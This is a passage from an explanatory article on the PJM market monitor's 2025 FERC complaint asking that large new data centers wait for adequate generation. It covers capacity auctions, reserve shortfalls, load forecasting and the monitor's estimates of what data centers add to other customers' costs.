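# The PJM market monitor's request that new data centers wait until there is enough generation

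## What the market monitor asked for, and of whom

PJM Interconnection is a non-profit company that operates the electricity grid and the wholesale power markets in all or part of 13 eastern US states and Washington, DC, where about 67 million people live. On 25 November 2025 Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that serves as PJM's market monitor, filed a complaint against PJM at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that regulates PJM. The complaint concerned data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services. The monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large new data centers only when power plants and transmission lines can serve them reliably. FERC denied the complaint on 23 March 2026, and the dispute has continued in other proceedings.

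### PJM, FERC and the market monitor

PJM coordinates power producers, which own the plants, and utilities such as Dominion Energy in Virginia, which own the wires and deliver the electricity. Its operators decide which plants run from minute to minute so that supply matches demand, its auctions set wholesale prices, and its planners work out which new transmission lines the region needs. Utilities and retail suppliers buy in those markets and bill homes and businesses for the cost. A board of managers makes the major decisions, usually after long talks with "stakeholders": power producers, utilities, big customers, consumer advocates and state officials.

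A data center developer normally applies to the local utility, rather than to PJM, for a connection. The utility tells PJM about the new demand, and PJM includes it in its forecasts and plans. Owners of new power plants, however, have to wait in a PJM queue. In much of the complaint, the market monitor is in effect asking why large customers should not have to wait in one too.

FERC regulates the transmission of electricity between states and wholesale sales, meaning sales to a company that will resell the power. Retail sales and local distribution lines belong to the states. PJM's rates and terms of service sit in a document called the tariff, which needs FERC's approval, and the legal test for anything in it is whether it is "just and reasonable", a phrase from the Federal Power Act. There are two ways to change a tariff. Under section 205 of the Act, PJM proposes a change and FERC accepts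 or rejects it. Under section 206, someone else attacks the rules as they stand, and that person has to prove that those rules are unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory before FERC will put anything in their place. The monitor took the second route, which is the harder one, and PJM (2025) lost no time in quoting the burden of proof back at it. (The complaint also cites a "Rule 206". Despite the number, that is a separate FERC regulation on what a complaint must contain.)

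The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, works under a contract with PJM but is deliberately free to bring a case against it. FERC relies on competition to keep wholesale prices just and reasonable, where regulators once set prices from a utility's costs. It therefore requires the grid operators it regulates to have a market monitor, which checks that the competition is real. According to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), the firm dates from 1 August 2008 and is independent of the companies that trade in PJM's markets, of PJM's management and of its board. It answers to FERC for its monitoring, and to the PJM board only for the administration of the contract.

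Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, can publish findings, attend stakeholder meetings and make proposals there, but enforcement is up to FERC. If he thinks PJM is about to make a serious mistake and cannot persuade the board to change course, his only remaining option is more or less to file a complaint at FERC, as anyone may. The proceeding resembles a lawsuit, with an answer from the other side and briefs from third parties, but FERC decides the case. FERC has also taken a broad view of the monitor's role in other cases. *FERC Defends PJM Monitor's Role in Reactive Service Case*, an article in the trade publication RTO Insider, covers one in which the agency ruled that the monitor could take part in negotiations over particular generators and was not limited to market-wide questions.

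The dispute over data centers is about capacity, and the monitor does not oppose PJM's markets in general. A year after the complaint, Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) reviewed the separate energy market favorably for the first nine months of 2026.

### Capacity and curtailment

Buyers in PJM pay for both energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity itself, hour by hour. Capacity is a power plant owner's commitment to have the plant available when demand peaks, and the owner is paid for this even in a year when the plant hardly runs. Demand and capacity are both measured in megawatts (MW). A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

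PJM buys capacity mainly through the Base Residual Auction, which covers a future year running from June to May. For example, the auction whose results PJM announced on 17 December 2025 covers the year starting on 1 June 2027. To decide how much capacity it needs, PJM forecasts that year's highest demand and adds a reserve margin to allow for breakdowns, extreme weather and forecast errors. It sets the margin by a "one-in-10" standard (PJM, 2025), which the industry usually takes to mean a supply shortage on about one day in ten years.

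PJM distinguishes a plant's installed capacity, the most it can produce, from its accredited capacity, the amount it may offer in the auction. A solar farm's accredited capacity is far below its installed capacity because the sun may be down when demand peaks. The region has resource adequacy when its total accredited capacity covers peak demand plus the reserve margin.

The target is based on a forecast, so a planned data center can raise both the target and the price everyone pays before construction begins. This is one reason the monitor objects to adding data centers first and looking for supply afterwards. The other reason is reliability, because a region that misses its target has less spare capacity. That does not cause immediate blackouts, but it makes a heat wave or a run of plant failures more likely to use up the spare capacity.

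At that point somebody has to use less electricity. Some customers volunteer, through "demand response" programs that pay them to cut back when supply is tight. If that is not enough, the operator has to order customers to take less from the grid, which is called curtailment. In the worst case, utilities impose "rolling blackouts", switching off one area after another for short periods so that the whole system does not fail. A data center with its own backup generators can keep running through a curtailment. In the complaint, the market monitor does not distinguish curtailments from blackouts, and puts "black outs" in brackets directly after "load curtailments".

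### The relief in the complaint

Monitoring Analytics' *Complaint of the Independent Market Monitor for PJM* is a short document, 13 pages without its attachment. It asks FERC for three things:

1. A finding that PJM has authority to add large new data centers "only when they can be served reliably", where reliability means adequate transmission and adequate capacity together.
2. An order "directing PJM to file tariff language stating this explicitly".
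3. A finding that PJM acts unjustly and unreasonably through its "failure to clarify and enforce its existing rules" and through leaving reliable, affordable service unprotected.

The first item, that PJM has authority to add a data center only under some condition, could mean that PJM *may* make the data center wait or that it *must*. The monitor argues for both. On one page it writes that PJM "has the authority to create a load queue", which sounds like a permission. A few pages later it writes that no rule authorizes PJM to provide additional service that it knows it cannot provide reliably, which is closer to a prohibition. The third item supports the stricter reading, because in granting it FERC would have blamed PJM for not using its authority.

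On either reading, the monitor's position is that PJM already has the power to make new data centers wait, under its existing rules on resource adequacy and transmission planning, so the monitor was not asking FERC to create it. The monitor also held that PJM and most of its stakeholders had spent the autumn assuming otherwise without giving a reason. The tariff language is partly a precaution in case the monitor had misread the current rules. It wrote that more explicit ones were "plainly needed" either way.

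By the monitor's definition, a customer receives reliable service if the transmission system can deliver the power and there is enough capacity to cover the customer's demand plus a reserve margin. The monitor argued that PJM has a duty to serve its customers reliably, so it cannot properly take on new ones it knows it cannot serve that way. The monitor was responding to PJM's September 2025 suggestion to connect data centers as "non-capacity-backed load", meaning customers without capacity behind them who would have to accept mandatory curtailment in a shortage. It answered that PJM has neither the authority nor the means to enforce such cuts, and would end up recommending who should lose power.

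The monitor was in a hurry partly because PJM's board was about to choose its own policy. It asked FERC to signal that a ruling was coming, and then to rule soon, arguing that this would make the board's task "significantly more manageable". PJM saw this as an attempt to rule out options the board was still considering.

The complaint does not specify how many megawatts make a data center "large", who would go first in the queue, what evidence of new supply would get a project out of it, or how long a project might have to wait. PJM would presumably have worked out these details in the tariff filing if FERC had ordered one.

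The monitor asked that new data centers wait until there was enough generation, not that they be banned. "All loads should be served," it wrote, and added in the next sentence that all of them should be served reliably. Data centers already running would have kept their connections. Headlines sometimes made the request sound harsher. Bloomberg Law's *Grid Watchdog Wants PJM to Have Authority to Reject Data Centers* (2025) uses "reject" where the complaint uses "wait".

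The monitor also did not want to hold back data centers that bring their own supply. On 14 October, in the stakeholder talks, Monitoring Analytics (2025) had proposed that large data centers bring new generation with them and connect once both are ready. The new plant would sell into the capacity auction like any other, and the auction would also include the data center's demand, so supply and demand would rise together. In a memo of 24 October, Monitoring Analytics (2025) described this as a way to let data centers come to market "as quickly as feasible" without a "massive wealth transfer" from other customers.

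The complaint is narrower than that proposal. In it, the monitor asks FERC to confirm that PJM can make data centers wait, but does not specify how they might shorten the wait. The obvious way would have been to bring a power plant. A developer without one could have waited for years, and might have seen little difference between that and being refused.

### The November filing and the January headlines

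The monitor's complaint is dated 25 November 2025, six days after the stakeholder talks ended without agreement. Bloomberg Law reported it the same afternoon. Utility Dive, a trade news site, followed with a longer account in which a PJM spokesman, Jeffrey Shields, said only that the company was reviewing the filing. Many people first heard of the request in January 2026, which has caused some confusion about when the monitor made it.

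The wider public learned of the request from the Wall Street Journal, which published its story by 13 January 2026. The Independent's *East coast could soon get rolling blackouts during summer* (2026) drew on the story that same day, US time, and Slashdot's *America's Biggest Power Grid Operator Has an AI Problem* brought it to a technology audience. The Journal's story was about the strain on PJM as a whole. PJM expected demand to grow by 4.8% a year for the next decade, after a long period of almost no growth, and old plants were retiring faster than companies could build new ones. Mark Christie, a former chairman of FERC, said that the reliability risk had moved from the horizon to "across the street". The warning was that PJM might have to use rolling blackouts during a summer heat wave or a winter freeze.

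Newser's *AI Data Centers Strain Nation's Largest Power Grid* (2026), a summary from 14 January, mentions the monitor's request in its last paragraph but gives no date for it, so a reader could easily have missed that the request was already seven weeks old. Newser also quotes the monitor as warning that PJM would end up "allocating blackouts rather than ensuring reliability". The complaint makes the same point more formally, referring to "the allocation of load curtailments".

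A severe cold snap hit two weeks later, and on 26 January Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed an emergency order that let PJM direct data centers and other large sites to run their backup generators. Bloomberg Law's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026) said the order was meant to prevent rolling blackouts. PJM (2026), which had asked for the order, described it as a last resort, for use just before or during the most severe level of grid emergency. The order was separate from the complaint. It came from a different part of the government, under a different section of the Federal Power Act, and applied to customers already served by PJM's grid.

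The monitor does not seem to have made a second request in January, but on 5 January it published a report on the December capacity auction. According to Utility Dive, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, including about $6.2 billion to data centers not yet built. It presented the same analysis at a meeting of PJM's members on 22 January, in Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The analysis provided newer figures for the complaint's argument about cost.

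The monitor also filed comments in a related case. On 18 December, FERC had ordered PJM to revise its rules for data centers that connect alongside a power plant, and PJM submitted its revisions on 20 January. Monitoring Analytics' *Comments of the Independent Market Monitor for PJM* (2026), filed by 20 February, objected that PJM had not addressed "the most important issue", which was how to add large amounts of data center demand without charging other customers for it. The comments focused more on cost and less on blackouts than the complaint had.

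The monitor probably did not file another pleading in the complaint's docket in January. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) describes the filings of PJM, the protesters and the supporters at some length and mentions no such pleading. The monitor had already repeated its case on 5 December, in reply comments on a national rule for connecting large customers that the Energy Secretary had told FERC to consider.

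### Timeline

- 18 August 2025: PJM's board opened fast-track stakeholder talks on large new customers.
- 23 October 2025: The Energy Secretary directed FERC to begin work on a national rule for connecting large customers.
- 19 November 2025: The talks ended; PJM (2026) later confirmed that none of the 12 proposals had won consensus.
- 25 November 2025: The market monitor filed the complaint.
- 15 December 2025: PJM asked FERC to deny it.
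- 17 December 2025: PJM announced the first capacity auction in which the entire region fell short of its reliability requirement.
- December 2025: OPSI (2025), the organization of state utility regulators in PJM's territory, opposed the monitor's remedy in a late answer.
- 5 January 2026: The market monitor published its report on the December auction.
- 13 January 2026: Press coverage of the Wall Street Journal's story on PJM began to spread.
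- 16 January 2026: PJM (2026) announced its board's decision to "connect and manage" large loads, curtailing those without matching capacity first, and to buy extra capacity in a special "backstop" procurement.
- 22 January 2026: PJM's board chair called a parallel plan from the Energy Department and state governors an unprecedented intervention, as the trade group Advanced Energy United reported.
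- 26 January 2026: The Energy Secretary authorized PJM to direct large customers' backup generators to run.
- 23 March 2026: FERC denied the complaint, an order that appears in PJM's *MC Legal Report* (2026); the vote was unanimous, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026).
- Week of 18 May 2026: The Energy Department let PJM curtail data centers during a heat wave, as Zhang reported in *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* (2026).
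- 18 June 2026: FERC told grid operators to fix their data center rules, as Sorg and Paullin reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026).
- 20 July 2026: Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, reported the market monitor's estimate for the latest auction.
- 20 August 2026: Patel (2026), in *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, described PJM's plans for curtailment rules and a backstop procurement.
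- Around the start of October 2026: FERC froze the backstop procurement, by the dating in Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026).
- 9 October 2026: FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads, as Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026).
- 3 November 2026: Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reported that the procurement might shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW.
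- 16 November 2026: PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants in a single one-year review, as Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, reported that the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates wanted the December auction put off until PJM took data centers out of the forecast.

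## Whether PJM has enough generation for new data centers

The complaint rests on the factual claim that PJM does not have the capacity to serve large new data centers reliably. The evidence for this was fairly weak when the monitor filed in November 2025. It is much stronger now, because PJM fell more than 6,500 MW short of its target in each of the next two capacity auctions. However, PJM measures a shortfall against forecast demand, and in autumn 2026 utilities were cutting their forecasts, perhaps by enough to remove most of the gap.

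### How PJM decides what is enough

No grid operator can rule out a shortage, since a severe enough combination of extreme weather and breakdowns would cause one. PJM's one-in-10 standard allows an average of 0.1 shortage days a year, which engineers call the "loss of load expectation". The standard counts only the number of days, so an evening when the region is 50 MW short for an hour counts as much as one when it is 5,000 MW short until midnight.

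To set the reserve margin, PJM's planners simulate a given year many times, with different weather and breakdowns, until they find the amount of capacity that meets this standard. The margin was 14.7% for the year starting in June 2021 and is 20% for the years starting in June 2027 and June 2028. It probably rose partly because more of the risk now falls in winter, when solar panels produce little at the dawn peak.

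The 20% refers to installed capacity. PJM accredits each type of plant according to how much it is likely to help in the riskiest hours. This lowers the rating of gas plants as well as solar farms, since a deep freeze can knock out many gas plants at once. PJM adopted the current method, "effective load carrying capability", with the auction for 2025/26. It estimates that this change and some related ones reduced the region's accredited supply by about 2,600 MW without any plant closing.

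PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* contains the formula that combines all this:

requirement = forecast peak demand × (1 + reserve margin) × average accreditation

For example, a small region that expects a peak of 1,000 MW and needs a 20% margin must have 1,200 MW of installed capacity. If its plants have an average accreditation of 78%, that equals 936 MW of accredited capacity (1,200 × 0.78). The accredited requirement is lower than the peak because the plants are counted at an average of 78% of their installed capacity.

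Now a data center that will use 100 MW at the peak asks to connect. The requirement rises to about 1,030 MW (1,100 × 1.2 × 0.78), so the region needs another 94 MW of accredited capacity, which is equivalent to 120 MW of average plants. If the region connects the data center without adding capacity, it will miss its target by 94 MW. It will still have 1,200 MW of plants for a peak of 1,100 MW, but its margin will have dropped from 20% to 9%.

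PJM's actual figures for 2028/29 are close to these. The margin multiplied by the average accreditation is 0.9401, and the forecast peak is about 165,950 MW, so the requirement is 156,013 MW.

### The last three auctions

In the complaint, Monitoring Analytics reported that the auction for 2026/27 had left PJM about 200 MW short, and that the capacity actually available on 1 June 2025 had been short by about as much. The monitor called this shortfall "relatively small", at about 0.15% of what PJM bought in that auction, but presented it as a warning sign. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) instead shows a reserve margin of 18.9% for 2026/27, above the target of 18.6%. PJM estimates these margins by converting accredited capacity back into installed capacity, which may explain the disagreement. By either measure the region was almost exactly on target, so readers could reasonably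 have doubted, when the complaint came out, that there was an emergency.

Three weeks later PJM announced the results for 2027/28. It had secured 145,777 MW of accredited capacity, including 11,299 MW from utilities that arrange their own supply outside the auction. That was 6,517 MW less than it needed, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026). The shortfall announced that day was 6,623 MW, as Marcellus Drilling News reported. The difference matches the 106.5 MW that PJM later subtracted from the requirement to account for customers who cut their use when prices are high. The auction itself had bought about 270 MW more than the previous one, so the shortfall arose mainly because the requirement had grown.

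The auction for 2028/29, whose results PJM announced on 14 July 2026, had a similar result. PJM secured 149,182 MW, which was 6,831 MW short of its 156,013 MW requirement. The table below shows the reserve margins since the auction for 2020/21, including utilities that supply themselves.

| Year starting in June | Target margin | Margin secured | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
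| 2020 | 15.5% | 23.3% | +7.8 |
| 2021 | 14.7% | 21.5% | +6.8 |
| 2022 | 14.9% | 19.9% | +5.0 |
| 2023 | 14.9% | 20.3% | +5.4 |
| 2024 | 17.7% | 20.4% | +2.7 |
| 2025 | 17.8% | 18.5% | +0.7 |
| 2026 | 18.6% | 18.9% | +0.3 |
| 2027 | 20.0% | 14.9% | −5.1 |
| 2028 | 20.0% | 14.7% | −5.3 |

The rows before 2025 use the older accreditation method, so the comparison is rough. Still, PJM went from a comfortable surplus to a clear deficit in a few years. The largest drop, 5.4 points, came with the auction for 2027/28.

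The 2028/29 auction bought 3,733 MW more capacity than the previous one, but new plants and upgrades to old ones made up only 525 MW of the capacity it bought. Most of the increase came from higher accreditation of existing plants and from owners offering capacity that they had left out the year before. Higher accreditation also raises the requirement. The requirement grew by 3,613 MW, with about 1,300 MW coming from higher forecast demand and the rest from the new accreditation ratings, so the gap between the requirement and the capacity bought hardly changed.

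Both auctions had a price cap, and PJM rejected offers above it, but those offers account for only a little of the shortfall. About 810 MW of offers went unsold in December and about 1,280 MW in July. Even if PJM had bought them all, it would have been more than 5,500 MW short each time. The cap may also have discouraged some owners from offering at all, but that effect is harder to measure.

### A missed target and a blackout

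Even after missing its target by 6,831 MW, PJM would have about 24,000 MW of installed capacity above the forecast peak for 2028, a margin of 14.7%. PJM wrote that it would have to run the system "with slimmer reserves and greater level of risk". It would take unusual weather or many breakdowns, and probably both at once, to use up that margin.

PJM's *Review of 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Results* (2025) lists several ways the gap could still narrow before June 2027. PJM might lower its demand forecast, and owners might keep running plants that they had planned to close. Some plants that can commit capacity only in winter were not paired with summer capacity in the auction, but they would probably still be available in winter.

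PJM's supply has been tight in 2026, but not desperately so. At the start of July, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that demand might pass the summer record of 165,563 MW, set in 2006, and that PJM had permission to curtail data centers "as a last resort". For the coming winter, PJM (2026) expects to have 182,426 MW of operational capacity for a record winter peak of about 147,500 MW, plus some 3,200 MW of exports. It expects to meet that demand under normal conditions but warned that margins were getting tighter.

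The risk of shortages could grow quickly if demand keeps rising and supply does not. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission hired the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics to model the coming decade. DiGangi (2026) reported in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* that, in the worst case, the region would have shortages on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times what PJM's standard allows. This is the most extreme of a range of scenarios, not a forecast, but it suggests that a region that connects data centers without new supply could eventually go from slimmer reserves to regular shortages.

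Whether the monitor's premise is true therefore depends partly on what "reliably" means. By the monitor's definition, which includes the full reserve margin, PJM cannot reliably serve new data centers in 2027/28 or 2028/29 unless forecasts fall or new supply is added. The definition is reasonable because it applies PJM's own standard, but it treats a gradual change in risk as a yes-or-no question. A region 200 MW below its target is hardly more dangerous than one 200 MW above it, yet on a strict reading every large new data center would have to wait in the first region and none would in the second. This objection is much weaker when the shortfall is 6,800 MW.

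### Why supply has not kept up

Part of the explanation is that PJM entered the data center boom with little spare generation. Owners retired about 54 GW of plants between 2011 and 2023, roughly the capacity of New York State's entire grid. PJM says this did little harm at the time because new gas plants replaced the old coal ones and demand was flat. But the retirements used up the region's surplus, and demand began to climb around 2024. Retirements have continued. *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (Kasznica, Cooper and Landau, 2026) cites a letter from PJM's board that puts them at roughly 15 GW since 2022, a period that overlaps with the earlier count.

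New plants have been slow to replace them. To be ready by June 2027, a plant probably had to join PJM's connection queue between 2015 and 2021, before anyone was planning for this much demand. PJM has since changed the process and expects new applicants to get through in one to two years. It now argues that the main obstacles are outside its control. About 57 GW of projects have finished PJM's studies and have signed or been offered a connection agreement, but many are not being built. Developers have also canceled about 24 GW of projects since 2020 after signing agreements, more than half of it gas.

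PJM attributes these delays mainly to permits and equipment. Permitting accounted for 29% of the changes developers made to their construction schedules from 2023 to 2025. The wait for a gas turbine or a large transformer has grown from about 18 months to between three and four years. PJM has an obvious interest in saying that its queue is no longer the problem, and long delays in the old queue may be why some of the plants are missing in 2027. But the equipment shortage is real, and a faster queue would not end it.

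A very large data center can be ready in 12 to 18 months, but a new gas plant now takes 44 months, up from 24. PJM normally holds its capacity auction about three years before the capacity is needed, which used to give winners time to build. It held the last two auctions only about 18 and 23 months ahead because of earlier delays. A developer who ordered a turbine right after the December 2025 auction could not finish the plant until well after June 2027, when the capacity is due.

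Because of these delays, new gas plants cannot close the gap in the next couple of years, however much PJM is willing to pay. This is probably the best support for the monitor's premise. PJM largely agrees, and wrote in February 2026 that no short-term change to its market rules could overcome the problem right away. The gap may also keep growing. Bloomberg's *PJM Sees Major Power Shortfall Over Next Decade Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that PJM executives warned of a shortfall of up to 60 GW over ten years unless the region took unprecedented action to get plants built.

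### How a planned data center enters the forecast

These shortfalls all depend on PJM's demand forecast. The 2025 forecast, in use when the monitor filed its complaint, had peak demand growing by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030. Data centers accounted for about 30 GW of that, so peak demand would barely grow without them. After reviewing new requests later in the year, PJM still expected data centers to add up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030, according to the *Planning* chapter of its annual report. In the complaint, the monitor called data center growth "the primary reason" for the tight balance of supply and demand.

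Because PJM has no queue for large customers, its forecast relies on what the utilities report. Each July, PJM asks utilities for their expected large loads, and in September the utilities present their figures to a PJM committee. PJM reviews the requests during the autumn and publishes the forecast in January (PJM, 2026).

PJM accepts only some of the demand that utilities submit. A project due within about three years counts only if it is "firm", which according to Power Magazine means that the developer has a contract for electric service or a commitment to construction. PJM counts only part of the demand from later projects. The research company Modo Energy calculates that utilities asked PJM to count roughly 60 GW for 2030 and that PJM accepted 34 GW.

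The requests overstate demand partly because a company that wants to build one data center may approach several utilities to see which can connect it soonest, and each utility may report the project as its own. In its annual report, PJM wrote that it needs accurate information from the utilities to avoid this double-counting. Other projects have no financing or no tenant and may never go ahead. A utility often cannot tell which these are, and until recently it had little reason to find out, because overstating demand had few consequences for it.

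By the autumn of 2025, the requests had become hard to believe. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) totals them at 32 GW of large loads for 2028, compared with about 19 GW for the same year in the previous forecast. The office represents Maryland's household customers, who would help pay for any excess, and it called the requests "gargantuan". PJM's own executives also warned that the utilities' figures had grown to irrational levels, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*.

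PJM applied its stricter rules in the January 2026 forecast, which lowered the expected peak by about 4 GW for summer 2027 and by 4.4 GW, or 2.6%, for summer 2028. Utility Dive reported that the 2027 cut alone reduced the shortfall for 2027/28 to about 2.6 GW, which is less than half of December's figure. PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026) attributes the lower near-term figures for large loads to the new requirement for firm commitments. Updated forecasts for the economy and electric vehicles also contributed.

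For the longer term, however, PJM raised its forecast. It now expects the summer peak to grow by 3.6% a year, up from 3.1%, and to reach about 222 GW in 2036. (The 4.8% a year in the January headlines was probably growth in total consumption, which rises faster than the peak because data centers also run at night.)

PJM used the lower January forecast in the auction for 2028/29 and still came up 6,831 MW short. Inflated requests cannot explain the whole gap, unless many doubtful projects also got through the stricter rules.

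### What the autumn 2026 cuts do to the premise

Some data center projects apparently drop out when utilities ask for firmer financial commitments. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Exelon's 40% Forecast Drop Offers a Warning for Ohio* (August 2026) describes how Exelon, which owns utilities in Illinois and the Mid-Atlantic, began requiring such commitments from developers and saw its list of "high probability" projects shrink from 18 GW to 11 GW. The association had a reason to publicize the case, because it represents industrial customers who do not want to pay for unnecessary power plants. But Exelon itself had considered these projects likely.

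PJM tightened its checks for the 2027 forecast. Utilities must now ask their large customers whether they have made the same request elsewhere, and must give state regulators a chance to comment. PJM also hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to independently assess data center demand. The firm found that shortages of turbines and copper may hold back data centers as well as power plants, according to S&P Global's *Gas turbine, copper supply seen as near-term data center constraints in PJM* (2026).

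Howland later reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated the backstop procurement, with which PJM plans to fill the 2028/29 shortfall, might shrink from about 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW. The reason was that utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads. If the lower forecasts account for the whole reduction, PJM's formula implies that utilities removed about 6,600 MW of peak demand for 2028. That is larger than the cut that drew so much attention in January, and is in addition to it.

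The 630 MW figure may not be a reliable measure of the shortage, because it is the low end of an outside estimate and PJM will not settle the final purchase amount until 28 April 2027 (PJM, 2026). PJM will also subtract any capacity that large customers have secured through private contracts, so a smaller purchase could partly mean that data centers have found their own supply.

The utilities' incentives have changed too. Under the plan that PJM filed on 29 October, an area's share of the cost depends on the growth in large loads that its utilities report. Utilities used to lose little by reporting too much, but now they have a reason to report only the growth they are sure of. Ascend Analytics' *Key Implications of PJM’s Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process* had suggested that forecasts might become more conservative once they carried costs. Some of the missing 6,600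 MW was probably never going to be built, but some may have gone unreported and could still need power in 2028.

If the low estimate is right, the premise that PJM lacks the generation for new data centers will look much weaker for 2028/29. A gap of 630 MW is 0.4% of the requirement, closer to the 200 MW in the complaint than to the gap in either of the last two auctions. PJM could then serve nearly all the data centers that utilities still vouch for, so stating the premise without qualification would be wrong, or at least badly exaggerated. PJM would still have little room for more, and new gas plants would be no quicker to build.

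The monitor's argument applies whether the gap is 630 MW or 6,800 MW, so it does not strictly depend on the high forecast. A queue would delay only projects that really wanted to connect, so duplicate and speculative requests would do less damage than they do in an auction, where PJM tries to buy capacity for them. A lower forecast would make the queue less urgent, because fewer data centers would have to wait, and probably for less time.

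The monitor has become one of the forecast's main critics. In November 2026, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked for a delay to the December auction. They argued that holding it with data centers still in the forecast would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars, Howland reported. PJM was still working on its next forecast at the time and plans to publish it in January 2027. The committee that reviews the forecast had the Charles River Associates study on its agenda for 24 November, according to PJM's *Load Analysis Subcommittee* page.

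## What data center demand adds to other customers' bills

The complaint's second premise is that large new data centers raise costs for everyone else in PJM. The market monitor estimates that data centers added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four capacity auctions, 46% of the total. Few people dispute that data centers pushed prices up, but there is disagreement about how much of the increase to attribute to them and whether high prices are a harm or just the normal way to get power plants built. The monitor's figures are a reasonable estimate of what the auctions would have cost without data centers, at least in the short run, but they overstate what other customers pay if the data centers are built.

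### One price for all capacity

PJM pays every seller in the capacity auction the same price, even those that offered to sell for less. That price is roughly the highest offer PJM has to accept to get enough capacity, so one expensive plant can raise what PJM pays all the others.

The small region from the previous section needs 936 MW of accredited capacity, and another 94 MW once a 100 MW data center connects. Suppose that owners offer 936 MW at $100 per MW-day or less, and that the next plants cost $150. Before the data center connects, the region pays $93,600 a day. Afterwards it pays $154,500, because the higher price applies to all 1,030 MW. The data center pays $14,100 of this. Other customers pay $140,400, which is $46,800 more than before for the same capacity. Demand has risen by 10% and the total bill by 65%, with about three-quarters of the increase falling on customers whose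 demand did not change.

How much data centers add to other customers' bills depends on how quickly offers get more expensive as demand grows. PJM's auctions used to leave a lot of capacity unsold, over 22,000 MW in the auction for 2022/23, so extra demand cost little. In the auction for 2025/26, only about 1,000 MW went unsold. When nearly all the capacity on offer has been sold, more demand cannot add supply. It only raises the price along PJM's demand curve, which sets in advance how much PJM will pay at each level of scarcity.

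### Auction prices since 2024

PJM's capacity price for 2024/25 was $28.92 per MW-day. It rose to $269.92 for 2025/26 and $329.17 for 2026/27, the last result before the monitor filed its complaint. The next two auctions set prices of $333.44 for 2027/28 and $325.00 for 2028/29.

A price of $329.17 per MW-day comes to about $120,000 per megawatt over a year, compared with about $10,600 at the 2024/25 price. A household that draws 3 kilowatts when the region's demand peaks would account for roughly $360 a year in capacity costs instead of about $30, before adjustments for reserves and accreditation.

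The 2024/25 price was unusually low, though. The price had been $140 for 2021/22 and $164.77 for 2018/19, so the rise looks larger when measured from 2024/25 than from almost any earlier year. The total cost of the auction, which rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion from one auction to the next, exaggerates the rise further because it includes a large block of customers in Dominion's Virginia territory, which had been supplying itself outside the auction and then returned.

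The three most recent prices all equal a price cap. The cap differs slightly from year to year because PJM adjusts it for the accreditation of a typical gas plant, so the fall from $333.44 to $325.00 does not mean supply had become less tight.

### The monitor's reruns

The monitor estimates the effect of data centers by recalculating the auction's prices and quantities without their demand. It subtracts that demand from the peak forecast, which lowers the amount of capacity PJM needs, and keeps everything else the same, including the offers that owners made. It attributes the difference between the actual revenue and the recalculated revenue to data centers.

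The 2026/27 auction cost $16.12 billion, compared with $8.85 billion in the rerun. The difference is the $7.27 billion in the complaint. The complaint describes this as an 82.1% increase over the rerun cost, which is equivalent to 45% of the actual cost. Press reports use both percentages, which is one reason they seem to disagree. Adding the difference for the 2025/26 auction brought the total to $16.6 billion at the time of the complaint.

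The monitor has since estimated the effect of data centers on two more auctions. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), published in March, repeats the January report's finding that data center demand added $6.50 billion, or 65.5%, to the cost of the 2027/28 auction, and $23.1 billion over three auctions. For 2028/29, Joseph Bowring gave an estimate of $6.3 billion in an email to Utility Dive in July, before the full analysis was out.

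| Year starting in June | Total auction cost | Monitor's estimate for data centers | Share of total | Data center demand in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% | 7,927 MW |
| 2026 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% | 11,993 MW |
| 2027 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% | 17,071 MW |
| 2028 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% | – |

The demand figures come from slides that Monitoring Analytics showed PJM's members in January 2026.

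The arithmetic in the reruns is probably sound, though outsiders cannot easily check it because only PJM and the monitor see the individual offers. PJM (2024) responded to the monitor's first reruns of the 2025/26 auction and did not take exception to the results, but those reruns tested factors other than data center demand.

A more serious problem is that the monitor keeps the offers fixed. If nobody had expected data centers, prices would have been lower, and some owners would probably have closed old plants that they kept open. Supply would then have been smaller, and the price higher, than in the rerun. The reruns are therefore a better guide to how data centers affected one auction than to what PJM would look like if they had never come.

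### Why the price limits change the answer

The table shows that data center demand more than doubled between the first auction and the third, while the cost the monitor attributes to it fell by almost a third. The cost fell because of an agreement with Pennsylvania.

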